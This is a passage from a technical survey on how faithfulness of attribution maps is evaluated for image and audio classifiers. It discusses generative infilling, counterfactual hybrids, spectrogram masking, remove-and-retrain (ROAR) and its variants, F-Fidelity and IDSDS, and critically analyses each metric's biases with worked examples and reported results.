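On 1,533 ImageNet photographs, FIDO needed the fewest pixels when it used CA-GAN, the generative model also used in the test. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the shared model may have helped. However, FIDO also did better with a local average or a different generative network, which both base the fill on the surrounding pixels, than with blur, noise or the mean colour. The shared model is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

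Cropping produces a complete image without a generative model. In a test that Dabkowski and Gal proposed in 2017, the tester finds the smallest box around the highlighted pixels, enlarges its contents to full size and runs the classifier. The score is

$$\log \max(a, 0.05) - \log p$$

where $a$ is the box's share of the image and $p$ is the class probability for the crop. Lower is better. On 50,000 photographs, FIDO with CA-GAN scored −0.021 and Grad-CAM scored 0.433. A fixed box in the middle, covering half of every image, scored 0.414 without using any attribution map. Halving the area lowers the score by 0.69, and the loss of confidence raised it by only 0.08 compared with the whole image, presumably because photographers tend to centre their subjects.

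### What the generative model puts back

Picard and colleagues object that infilling can restore the removed evidence, and this applies to the classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them. If the tester removes the meadow, a good generative model fills in another meadow around the cow. If the tester removes the cow, the model may extend the meadow into the gap. The image contains grass in both cases, so the probability of "cow" hardly changes, and the test cannot distinguish the faithful map, which highlights the meadow, from the merely plausible one, which highlights the cow.

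Chang and colleagues removed random pixels from 1,000 photographs and measured how well different fills preserved the class. The two generative networks kept the class probability higher than blur, noise and the mean colour did. Chang and colleagues count this in favour of generated fills because random removal should not destroy the information about the object. The higher probability may arise because generated fills disturb the classifier less, or because they use the remaining pixels to restore evidence, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

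Generative models do not restore everything the mask removes. In a photograph of a goose, FIDO found a small region that preserved the classifier's score when a generative model filled in the rest. When Chang and colleagues also removed the head or body from that region by hand, the score fell because the model could not reconstruct enough of the bird from the remaining pixels.

A generative model can also invent evidence, such as a duck in a masked patch of lake. Averaging over several fills reduces the influence of an occasional duck, but not of a model that habitually adds them. Chang and colleagues expected their method to improve along with generative models. Better models will produce more natural images, but will also be better at restoring what the tester removed. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*,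 rejected infilling for this reason.

### Swapping regions between classes

A tester can avoid restoring the original class by putting the highlighted region into an image of another class. Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, did this with cycle-GANs, generative networks that translate images from one class into another and back:

1. Train a cycle-GAN for each pair of classes.
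2. Translate a real image $x_R$ of class $i$ into a counterfactual image $x_C$ of class $j$. Keep the pair only if the classifier gives $x_C$ a probability of at least 0.8 for class $j$.
3. Turn the attribution map into a mask $m$ by selecting the pixels above a threshold.
4. Copy those pixels from the real image into the counterfactual to make a hybrid.
5. Record how much the hybrid's probability for class $i$ exceeds the counterfactual's.
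6. Repeat with other thresholds, and plot the gain against the size of the mask.

In symbols, the hybrid and the gain are

$$x_H = m \odot x_R + (1-m) \odot x_C, \qquad \Delta = f(x_H)_i - f(x_C)_i$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The area under the curve is the DAC score, and higher is better. Suppose the gain rises in a straight line from 0 to 0.8 and then, more slowly, to 0.9 when the mask covers the whole image. A map that reaches 0.8 with 20% of the pixels scores 0.76, and one that needs 60% scores 0.58.

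Eckstein and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits (MNIST), electron microscope images of fruit fly synapses, and two artificial datasets of simple shapes. The synapse images suit such a test because a network can identify the neurotransmitter a synapse releases but human experts cannot, so nobody can judge a map by eye. The researchers adapted existing attribution methods to use the counterfactual as the reference input, and compared the adapted versions with the originals.

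| Map | MNIST | Synapses | Shapes A | Shapes B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, counterfactual reference | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| DeepLIFT, original | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM, counterfactual reference | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Grad-CAM, original | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Difference between the two images | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Random scores | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

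The adapted versions have an advantage because they use the same counterfactual as the test. The adapted DeepLIFT, for instance, multiplies each score by the difference between the two images, so pixels that are identical in both score zero. Copying those pixels cannot change the hybrid, so a map that highlights them wastes part of its mask.

A more serious problem is that the plain difference between the images ties for the best score on MNIST and comes close on both sets of shapes, even though it uses the classifier only to check that the translation succeeded. A high DAC score on these datasets may therefore show only that a map marks where the two classes differ. On the synapses, DeepLIFT's lead of 0.16 over the plain difference is better evidence that its map reflects the classifier.

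The gain also combines two effects, because copying a region both adds evidence for class $i$ and overwrites whatever class $j$ had there. For example, the classes in one of the shape datasets depend on which of three shapes is missing, so copying an empty patch over a shape can change the class. Eckstein and colleagues also fill small gaps in each mask and blur its edges to avoid visible seams, so the score applies to the smoothed mask rather than the original ranking of pixels.

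Hybrids need classes that look fairly similar. A cycle-GAN is unlikely to turn a mouse into a convincing tree, and covering every pair of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take 499,500 cycle-GANs. Discarding failed translations may also leave an unrepresentative set of images.

### Turning a masked spectrogram back into sound

Many audio classifiers take a spectrogram as input, a grid that shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. A tester can remove part of the grid and convert the rest back into sound. The grid does not record phase, the position of each wave in its cycle, so testers usually reuse the phase of the original recording.

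Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022), in *Listen to Interpret*, removed whole patterns of sound, not individual cells:

1. Learn a dictionary of recurring frequency patterns from the training recordings.
2. Divide a recording's spectrogram into layers, one per pattern, that add up to the original.
3. Score each pattern's relevance to the predicted class $c$, using a second network that reads the classifier's hidden layers and learns to imitate its output.
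4. Subtract the layers with relevance above a threshold, and convert the remainder into a new recording $x_2$.
5. Run the classifier on $x_2$ and calculate the fall in probability, which they call faithfulness:

$$\mathrm{FF}_x = f(x)_c - f(x_2)_c$$

Parekh and colleagues used ESC-50, a dataset of 2,000 five-second recordings in 50 classes of everyday sounds, and a dictionary of 100 patterns. At the lowest relevance threshold, 0.1, the median fall in the classifier's output was 0.113. At a threshold of 0.9, which removes far fewer patterns, it was 0.002. They report the median because removing patterns can add artefacts that change the output unpredictably.

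Removing the same average number of random patterns lowered the probability by less than 0.0001. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a pattern must be audible in a recording to get a high relevance score, while many of the 100 patterns may be almost silent in any five-second clip. Removing random patterns with the same total loudness would be a fairer control.

In *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024) trained a network, L-MAC, to produce a mask $M$ over the spectrogram $X$. They measured faithfulness on spectra (FF) and input fidelity (Fid-In):

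$$\mathrm{FF} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[f(X_n)_c - f(X_n \odot (1-M_n))_c\big]$$

$$\text{Fid-In} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_k f(X_n)_k = \arg\max_k f(X_n \odot M_n)_k\Big]$$

FF is the fall in output when the highlighted sound is removed. Fid-In is the share of recordings for which the classifier gives the highlighted sound alone the same top class as the whole recording. Higher is better for both. The 2024 paper describes the output in FF as a logit, while *Listenable Maps for Zero-Shot Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Della Libera and colleagues, 2024) uses a probability, so reports of FF need to state which was used.

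Both formulas use the masked spectrogram directly. L-MAC converts it into sound so that people can listen to the explanation. This sound can differ from the masked spectrogram, because a masked spectrogram is usually not the exact spectrogram of any sound. Scoring the masked spectrogram avoids artefacts from the conversion, but the scored input is then slightly different from what the listener hears.

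On ESC-50 test recordings with background noise, L-MAC had an FF of 0.20 and a Fid-In of 0.42, compared with 0.17 and 0.33 for Grad-CAM. The table shows the results after Paissan and colleagues added human speech to the recordings.

| Mask | Mean mask value | FF | Fid-In |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Listen to Interpret | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
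| Grad-CAM | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| L-MAC | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Everything highlighted | 1 | 0.35 | 1 |

A mask that highlights the whole spectrogram gets the best score on both metrics, so neither score means much unless the size of the mask is also known. L-MAC scores nearly as well with a mean mask value of only 0.05, which is a strong result. However, its training loss rewards a confident prediction from the highlighted part and penalises one from the rest, so these metrics largely test whether the training succeeded.

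A correct map can also get a low FF. Gupta, Ravanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice*, added a short burst of noise to speech recordings and trained a classifier to detect it. The attribution map clearly marked the burst, but FF was typically low. The burst spanned many frequencies, and masking by the map's uneven scores left enough noise for the classifier to detect.

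Gupta and colleagues' remedy is to remove complete slices of time. For classifiers that detect synthetic speech, they add up or average the attribution scores within each phoneme (a single speech sound) and mask the highest-scoring phonemes at every frequency. For Integrated Gradients, this raised FF from about 0.001 to 0.35 on speech from one voice generator and from about 0.00001 to 0.10 on speech from another. Masking random phonemes gave 0.27 and 0.037. Most of the improvement on the first generator therefore comes from removing whole slices of time, regardless of which phonemes they contain. On the second, the choice of phonemes matters more. Gupta and colleagues also chose some processing steps separately for each generator, selecting those that gave higher scores.

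### Reconstruction error as a score

A tester could skip the classifier and ask how closely the rebuilt input matches the original:

$$E = \lVert x - G(x_{\text{kept}}) \rVert^2$$

where $G$ rebuilds the input from the features that the mask keeps. This error measures how well those features predict the rest of the input. The classifier appears nowhere in the formula, so two classifiers that rely on different parts of a photograph would give the same mask the same score. A regular grid of isolated pixels would probably do well, since an infilling model can work out most of a photograph from it.

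Mean squared error also gives large areas more weight than small, decisive details. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, and only a four-pixel marking distinguishes two species of bird. If one rebuilt image gets just the marking wrong, by 0.5 per pixel, its error is 0.01. If another preserves the marking but makes 60 pixels of sky too bright by 0.2, its error is 0.024. The first image has the lower error even though it has lost the marking needed to tell the species apart.

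Few studies appear to score attribution maps by this error. A related metric in *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth* (2019) removes the lowest-scoring pixels, which together hold 5% of the total attribution, and measures how much the network's features change. Because this metric compares internal representations rather than images, it does depend on the network.

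Rate-distortion explanations sound closer to reconstruction error than they are. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, presented CartoonX, which describes an image as a sum of wavelets, small wave-like patterns of different sizes and positions. It searches for a mask $m$ that keeps few wavelets but preserves the class probability $\Phi_c$:

$$\max_m\; \mathbb{E}_u\Big[\Phi_c\big(T^{-1}(m \odot T(x) + (1-m) \odot u)\big)\Big] - \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

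Here $T$ converts the image into wavelet coefficients, $T^{-1}$ converts them back, and $u$ is random noise. The second term penalises large masks. Distortion means the change in the classifier's output rather than in the pixels.

Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues introduced the successor, ShearletX, in 2022. Its shearlets are elongated and can follow edges in many directions. Unlike a mask over pixels, ShearletX can separate a relevant edge from an irrelevant texture in the same place. It may also distort an object's colours if the classifier's output does not depend on them. Reconstruction error would penalise this distortion, even though it correctly reflects how the classifier works.

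They compare the explanation with the original image only through a hallucination score, which measures the edges in the explanation that are absent from the original. They measure these edges because they could form a pattern that activates the class by accident. They proved that masking shearlets cannot create new edges in an idealised continuous image. A low hallucination score rules out one kind of artefact, but it does not show that the classifier uses the remaining edges.

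L-MAC provides some evidence that closeness to the input and faithfulness can conflict. Its optional second stage of training rewards masks that leave the spectrogram close to the original. On mixtures of two recordings, a moderate reward reduced faithfulness by the paper's own metrics, with FF falling from 0.39 to 0.34 and Fid-In from 0.81 to 0.70. In a study with 15 listeners, the explanations for a small set of mixtures were rated slightly more pleasing after the extra training, with the average rising from 64.0 to 66.7 out of 100.

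Guided backpropagation is a more extreme case. It calculates a gradient but discards negative values as the gradient passes back through each layer. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that in a three-layer network with random weights and enough filters, the resulting map is approximately the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain.

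The reason is that only filters that respond to an image patch contribute to the map there. If a filter $w$ has random normal weights with standard deviation $c$, the average of the filters that respond to a patch $y$ points in the direction of the patch itself:

$$\mathbb{E}[w \mid w^{T}y > 0] = c\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

The ordinary gradient adds some of these filters and subtracts others, so they cancel out and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative contributions, so the sum resembles the patch. About a thousand filters are enough for a close match when each covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours.

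If treated as a rebuilt image, this map would get a nearly perfect reconstruction score, even though the random network has learned nothing about any class. In a trained network the recovery is only partial, but Nie and colleagues found that the maps for a photograph of a tabby cat were almost the same for the predicted class and for randomly chosen ones. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, also found the maps insensitive to replacing trained weights with random ones. Anyone using reconstruction error should therefore at least check whether the map changes with the class.

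### Realism, removal and knowledge of the model

Realistic inputs remain a problem even if the generative model is perfect. Suppose two sensors always give the same reading, and a classifier outputs the first reading, $x_1$, and ignores the second, $x_2$. At the input (1, 1), removing $x_1$ and filling it in from $x_2$ restores the 1, so the output does not change. Removing $x_2$ does not change it either. The correct map (1, 0) and the wrong map (0, 1) therefore get the same score. Replacing the removed reading with zero distinguishes the two maps, but only by using the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur in the data.

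Whether the tie matters depends on what the map is for. It makes no practical difference if the sensors will always agree, because a classifier that reads the first then behaves exactly like one that reads the second. But if the first sensor might fail, the owner needs to know which one the classifier reads, and only an unrealistic input can reveal that. The same applies to the cow classifier if it will be given images of cows on beaches.

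Hybrids partly avoid this problem because they deliberately put a region into the wrong context while keeping its texture natural. For ordinary infilling, testers can repeat the evaluation with a fixed replacement. If a map scores well with the fixed replacement but badly with generated content, it may highlight evidence that the generative model restores, or its good score may come from the damage that the fixed replacement causes.

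Inspecting the fills can help decide between these explanations. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) measure how much a classifier relies on a named concept, such as "smiling", by hiding the part of the image that shows it. They try seven fixed replacements and use a separate model trained on images and text to choose the one that best removes the concept. A tester could apply the same check to generated fills. It would detect a repainted meadow, but would miss a restored texture that the classifier uses if nobody had named that texture as a concept to check.

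## Retraining the classifier on masked inputs

Infilling makes masked images resemble the images a classifier was trained on. A tester can instead leave the grey patches in place and train a second classifier on images that contain them. The patches then don't lower accuracy just because they are unfamiliar. The drawback is that the tester is using the second classifier to score an attribution map of the first.

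### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the best-known test of this kind, remove and retrain (ROAR):

1. Train a classifier, and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10% of the pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new classifier with the same architecture, from random starting weights, on the altered training images.
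4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower is better, because it suggests that the map found pixels that matter for the task.
5. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

They tested 18 attribution methods and variants with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). They also ran the opposite test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. The two tests together produced 540 altered datasets, and training five networks on each took 2,700 runs. Few laboratories have the computing resources for that. Khakzar and colleagues needed 120 runs for eight methods on the small images of CIFAR-10, and left out ImageNet because of the computation required.

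Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images. The original network classified 0.5% of these images correctly, and a network retrained on such images classified 63.5% correctly. Accuracy on intact images was 76.7%. Most of the drop in accuracy without retraining therefore came from the unfamiliar input rather than lost information.

The table shows the retrained networks' accuracy, in per cent, after removal of the top-ranked 90%.

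| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 75.7 | 59.8 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal, and worse than an edge detector that doesn't use the classifier. They also did worse than random removal at nearly every smaller fraction. Only guided backpropagation at 10% did slightly better.

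SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than ordinary SmoothGrad, which did no better than random. In this experiment, SmoothGrad averaged the noisy gradients with their signs, while SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares and VarGrad takes their variance.

### What a new classifier can and cannot reveal

Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original classifier too. If it does not drop, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carry the same information. The second possibility is a serious problem for a test of faithfulness. For example, once ROAR has removed the grass that the cow classifier relies on, a new network can learn to recognise the animal instead. Its accuracy then stays high, and a map that faithfully highlighted the grass gets a poor score.

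Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark because, they argue, it can test only how informative features are in the data, not how important they are to a particular model.

An experiment by Hooker and colleagues on artificial data illustrates the distinction, although they interpret it differently. They generated inputs with 16 features according to

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

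where the label depends on whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are non-zero, so only four features contain the signal $z$. All 16 contain the nuisance $\eta$, which is roughly ten times as strong. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed the twelve features without signal first, which they regarded as the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, and they took this as a failure of the ordinary test. With retraining, accuracy held until all twelve were gone.

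A linear model fitted to these data uses the twelve features to estimate the nuisance and subtract it, so the ordinary test correctly showed that the original model relied on them. A new model can cancel the nuisance with the other four features, so ROAR also correctly showed that the task does not require the twelve. A ROAR score measures how well a new network of the same architecture can learn the task from what remains, and therefore describes the data and the training procedure.

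### A preference for solid masks

The arrangement of the remaining pixels also affects how well a network can learn from them. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each photograph in a dataset of birds without using any attribution map. A retrained network reached 71% accuracy when they removed scattered random pixels, but only 28% when they removed a single random rectangle. Removing scattered pixels leaves a coarse copy of the whole picture, whereas removing a rectangle can take away the entire bird.

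ROAR should therefore give better scores to maps that highlight solid regions. Song and colleagues tested this by blurring attribution maps before using them to mask images. A Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that spreads each local maximum improved it in 74. Among the unblurred maps, smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy. The results were similar for ROAD, a variant of ROAR.

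Song and colleagues correctly point out that blurring a map without using the classifier cannot add information about the classifier, so a better ROAR score does not show that the map contains more such information. But a blur can still improve the map's ranking, just as averaging several noisy thermometer readings usually gives a value closer to the true temperature without adding information. The random rectangle is stronger evidence of bias because it contains no information about the classifier for a blur to bring out.

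*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect for its own attribution method, which matched Grad-CAM on ROAR only after its maps were smoothed. The bias toward smooth maps may also partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad do well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that they seemed to remove whole objects. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the maps' smoothness alongside their ROAR scores.

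### Comparing the two ends of a ranking

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, train two sets of networks for each map. One set sees only the top-ranked fraction $k$ of the pixels, and the other sees only the bottom-ranked fraction $k$. Their metric, DiffROAR, is the difference in accuracy:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{top } k) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom } k)$$

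A positive value means that the higher-ranked pixels are more useful for learning the task. Random rankings average zero.

Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of the gradient, ignoring its sign. For small fully connected networks, DiffROAR was positive on photographs of house numbers, but the ranking was about as good as random on pictures of clothing. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, DiffROAR was negative whenever the networks saw less than 40% of the pixels, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful than those with the smallest.

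Robust networks, which are trained on images that an algorithm has altered slightly to cause mistakes, gave much better results. Their DiffROAR scores were positive on the house numbers and clothing at every fraction below 100%, and reasonably good for the ResNets. The scores rose further when training allowed larger alterations.

Like ROAR, DiffROAR measures what new networks can learn from the data, so it cannot show on its own that gradients misrepresent the original network. Shah and colleagues therefore built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top or bottom half and a meaningless pattern in the other. Blanking the pattern almost never changed a prediction, so the classifiers relied on the digit. The gradients of standard networks still highlighted both halves, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit.

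When the digit was always at the top, the standard networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues conclude that a gradient map can mark places where evidence appears in other images, even if the image being explained has none there. They call this feature leakage.

### Features that count against the class

Integrated Gradients has stronger theoretical support than random guessing, so its ROAR result needs explaining. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this result to negative scores. ROAR removes features from the highest score down, so it leaves features that count strongly against the class until last, and a retrained network can learn from them.

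Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs each of tigers, house cats and foxes. Ninety tigers, 30 cats and no foxes have stripes. The classifier treats stripes as evidence for "tiger", so they get positive scores in the tiger photographs and negative scores in the cat photographs. ROAR then removes the stripes from the tigers and leaves them on the cats. Before removal, 25% of striped animals were cats. Afterwards all of them are, so the retrained network can use a rule that did not exist in the original data. The information that stripes give about whether an animal is a cat rises from 0.015 to 0.175 bits.

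Cai and colleagues present this increase as a theorem, but it doesn't hold in every case that meets their conditions. If all 100 tigers and only one cat had stripes, the information would fall from 0.228 to 0.005 bits. Their proof uses an approximation that is accurate when the removed feature is rare in the whole dataset, which is more likely when there are many classes. The mechanism is still plausible for features that several classes share. In one of their examples, the pixels that remain of a handwritten 7 form a 1.

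Parts of the object can also get negative scores when a method explains the output probability. Suppose the logits for "cat" and "fox" are 2 and 1 without a pointed ear, and the ear adds 1 to the "cat" logit and 2 to the "fox" logit. The ear then lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.73 to 0.50, even though it raises the "cat" logit.

The results of Hooker and colleagues fit this account. On ImageNet, networks trained on either the top or the bottom tenth of pixels, as ranked by Integrated Gradients, were more accurate (70.4% and 68.2%) than networks trained on a random tenth (about 63.6%). When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, which ranks features by magnitude, the three basic methods did slightly better than random removal.

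Negative scores cannot explain the poor DiffROAR results for standard ResNets, though, because Shah and colleagues had already ranked by magnitude.

### Keeping features and training less

Cai and colleagues propose two ways around the problem. The first removes features in order of the magnitude of their scores, regardless of sign, but still leaves redundant features that the original classifier ignored and a new one can use. The second, called keep and retrain, keeps the highest-scoring features and removes the rest. This tests whether the map found sufficient evidence for the class, rather than all the evidence.

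Fine-tuning, which continues training from the existing weights, can replace full retraining to reduce computation. The version that needs the least computation updates only the last layer, the classification head. The hidden layers stay frozen, so they cannot learn to detect features that the original classifier overlooked. A high score means that the kept pixels still produce useful representations in the original network, so the test reflects the model being explained more closely than full retraining does.

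The reported 100-fold saving comes from fine-tuning on 10% of the data for 10% of the usual epochs (passes through the training data). In the paper's small experiments, the head trained for 10 epochs and full training took 30, 80 or 300, so the savings by the same calculation are 30-fold, 80-fold and 300-fold. The tester also needs attribution maps for only a tenth of the training images.

The table shows accuracy, in per cent, with 90% of the features removed. STL-10, like CIFAR-10, contains small photographs.

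| Dataset and test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ROAR (lower is better) | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, keep and retrain | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| MNIST, keep, head only | 32.9 | 59.2 | 74.2 | 96.5 |
| MNIST, remove by magnitude, head only (lower is better) | 32.9 | 22.1 | 23.1 | 11.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ROAR (lower is better) | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
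| CIFAR-10, keep and retrain | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| CIFAR-10, keep, head only | 19.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 31.6 |
| CIFAR-10, remove by magnitude, head only (lower is better) | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.3 | 19.7 |
| STL-10, ROAR (lower is better) | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| STL-10, keep and retrain | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |
| STL-10, keep, head only | 15.3 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 36.3 |
| STL-10, remove by magnitude, head only (lower is better) | 15.3 | 13.2 | 14.5 | 13.2 |

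Every method again did worse than random removal in ROAR, but better than random in the tests that keep the top features. For Integrated Gradients, classifiers retrained on the top tenth of the features were more accurate than those retrained on the bottom tenth, by 2.0 points on MNIST, 4.3 on CIFAR-10 and 11.3 on STL-10. When features were removed by magnitude on CIFAR-10, no method beat random at this fraction.

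Integrated Gradients came first in all the keep tests, although its lead over SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 with full retraining is within the variation between runs. Cai and colleagues cite this ranking as support for their tests because it matches what theory predicts. The support is weak, because they had rejected ROAR's ranking partly for failing to match the same prediction. Integrated Gradients also has an advantage in their tests, because they replace removed features with the same values it uses as its reference input.

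Keeping only the top-ranked features also introduces a bias, because a random tenth of the pixels is a coarse copy of the whole photograph, while a solid patch of the same size may show only part of the object. In Hooker and colleagues' keep test on ImageNet, VarGrad's top tenth gave only 53.4% accuracy, ten points below a random tenth, although VarGrad had the best ROAR score on that dataset. Hooker and colleagues considered the keep test poor at distinguishing methods. Cai and colleagues reply that they got this impression by mixing signed scores with magnitudes, but that does not explain why VarGrad fell below random.

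Cai and colleagues also ran the two head-only tests on ImageNet. With 40% of the pixels removed from a ResNet-50's inputs, random removal gave 43.3% accuracy. Keeping the pixels with the highest signed SmoothGrad scores gave 34.0%, which is worse than random. Removing pixels by the magnitude of their SmoothGrad scores gave 22.6%, close to the best result. SmoothGrad found relevant pixels, but its signs did not identify support for the class. One would expect this of a gradient, because its sign indicates whether brightening a pixel would raise the output, not whether the pixel's present value does.

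Cai and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients on a Swin transformer did little better than random when they kept its top pixels (57.4% against 51.6%) and worse than random when they removed pixels by magnitude (54.9%, where lower is better). They suggest that the output may have levelled off along most of the path from the reference input, or that the effects of interacting features may have cancelled out. For example, Integrated Gradients gives both features of $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ a score of zero at (1, 1) when the reference is (0, 0), because the output stays at zero along the path. Adding noise to the points on the path raised the result for keeping pixels to 69.3% and lowered the result for removing them to 38.5%, which is consistent with both explanations.

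### Adapting the classifier once

All the tests described so far train at least part of a network separately for each attribution method. A tester can instead train one network to classify randomly masked inputs, then use it to score every attribution map. This takes less compute, and the attribution methods cannot influence the training.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune a copy of the classifier on inputs from which they have removed up to a fraction $\beta$ of the features at random. To score a map, they take its $s$ highest-scoring features, remove a random share $\alpha$ of them, and record how far accuracy falls. They never remove more features than the fine-tuning covered, so with $d$ features in the input, the number removed is

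$$\min(\alpha s,\; \beta d)$$

For example, suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. If the map highlights 4,000 pixels, half of them would be 2,000, but $\beta$ limits the removal to 1,000. The tester repeats the random removal several times and averages the results. The tester computes a second score the same way by removing features outside the top $s$, and a smaller fall is better for that score.

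Zheng and colleagues tested whether the metric could recover a known order. They took maps from an established method and replaced increasing proportions of each map with noise, assuming that noisier maps are worse. For Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100, the scores for removing top features had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the correct order. The correlation was −0.81 for ordinary removal without fine-tuning and −0.99 for ROAR, which ranked the maps in almost exactly the reverse order. A preference for solid masks cannot explain this, since noise breaks a mask up. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the masks leaked information about the class or that the retraining did not converge properly.

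The advantage was smaller in Zheng and colleagues' other tests. When they removed the low-ranked features from images instead, all the metrics recovered the correct order. On text, ordinary removal already recovered it almost perfectly. They recommend first measuring the classifier's accuracy under random masks, and fine-tuning only if accuracy drops substantially. Their experiment shows that a metric can detect noise added to one method's maps, which is easier than ranking maps from two different methods.

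Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, match the training images to the test more closely. They divide each photograph into 16 patches and fine-tune the classifier with one random patch blanked out in half of the images. The test then blanks out one patch at a time and compares the fall in the logit with the sum of the attribution scores in that patch:

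$$\mathrm{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big(\big\langle A_{n,m}\big\rangle_m,\; \big\langle f(x_n) - f(x_n^{(m)})\big\rangle_m\Big)$$

Here $A_{n,m}$ is the total score in patch $m$ of image $n$, $x_n^{(m)}$ is the image without that patch, and $r$ is the rank correlation across the 16 patches. IDSDS stands for in-domain single-deletion score.

Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 took about seven hours and raised its accuracy on intact images from 76.1% to 76.9%. On images missing the patch whose removal was most damaging, accuracy rose from 41.9% to 54.0%. Fine-tuning changed the probability of the correct class by 0.049 on average, while the original ResNet-50 and VGG-16 differed by 0.133. The fine-tuned network is therefore similar to the original, but not a perfect substitute for it.

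Hesse and colleagues tested 23 attribution methods. On the ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients averaged over random reference images did best at 0.255, followed by Grad-CAM at 0.236. Integrated Gradients with a zero reference scored 0.196, RISE 0.131 and gradient saliency 0.127. Before fine-tuning, Grad-CAM clearly led with 0.342, against 0.261 for Integrated Gradients with random references. The ranking hardly changed when Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned and tested with noise or blur instead of zeros (rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.96). Fine-tuning the classifier on the replacement thus seems to remove much of the instability that fixed replacements cause in ordinary deletion tests.

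Ignoring the sign of attributions lowered the IDSDS score of Integrated Gradients from 0.196 to 0.111, whereas squaring them had improved its results on ROAR. The sign matters in IDSDS because removing a patch that counts against a class should raise the logit. ROAR instead measures how much information about the label remains, and evidence against a class is also informative.

A rank correlation does not depend on how confident a classifier is, so Hesse and colleagues also compare scores across classifiers. Most methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on the ResNet-50 and lower on a vision transformer. Scores fell as ResNets became deeper or wider and rose when Hesse and colleagues removed the layers that normalise activations. The most accurate classifiers tended to have the lowest scores.

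Some of these differences may not reflect the quality of the maps. BagNet-33, which has the highest score (0.797), processes small patches separately and adds up the evidence from them. Removing one patch at a time therefore suits it much better than it suits networks that combine distant patches.

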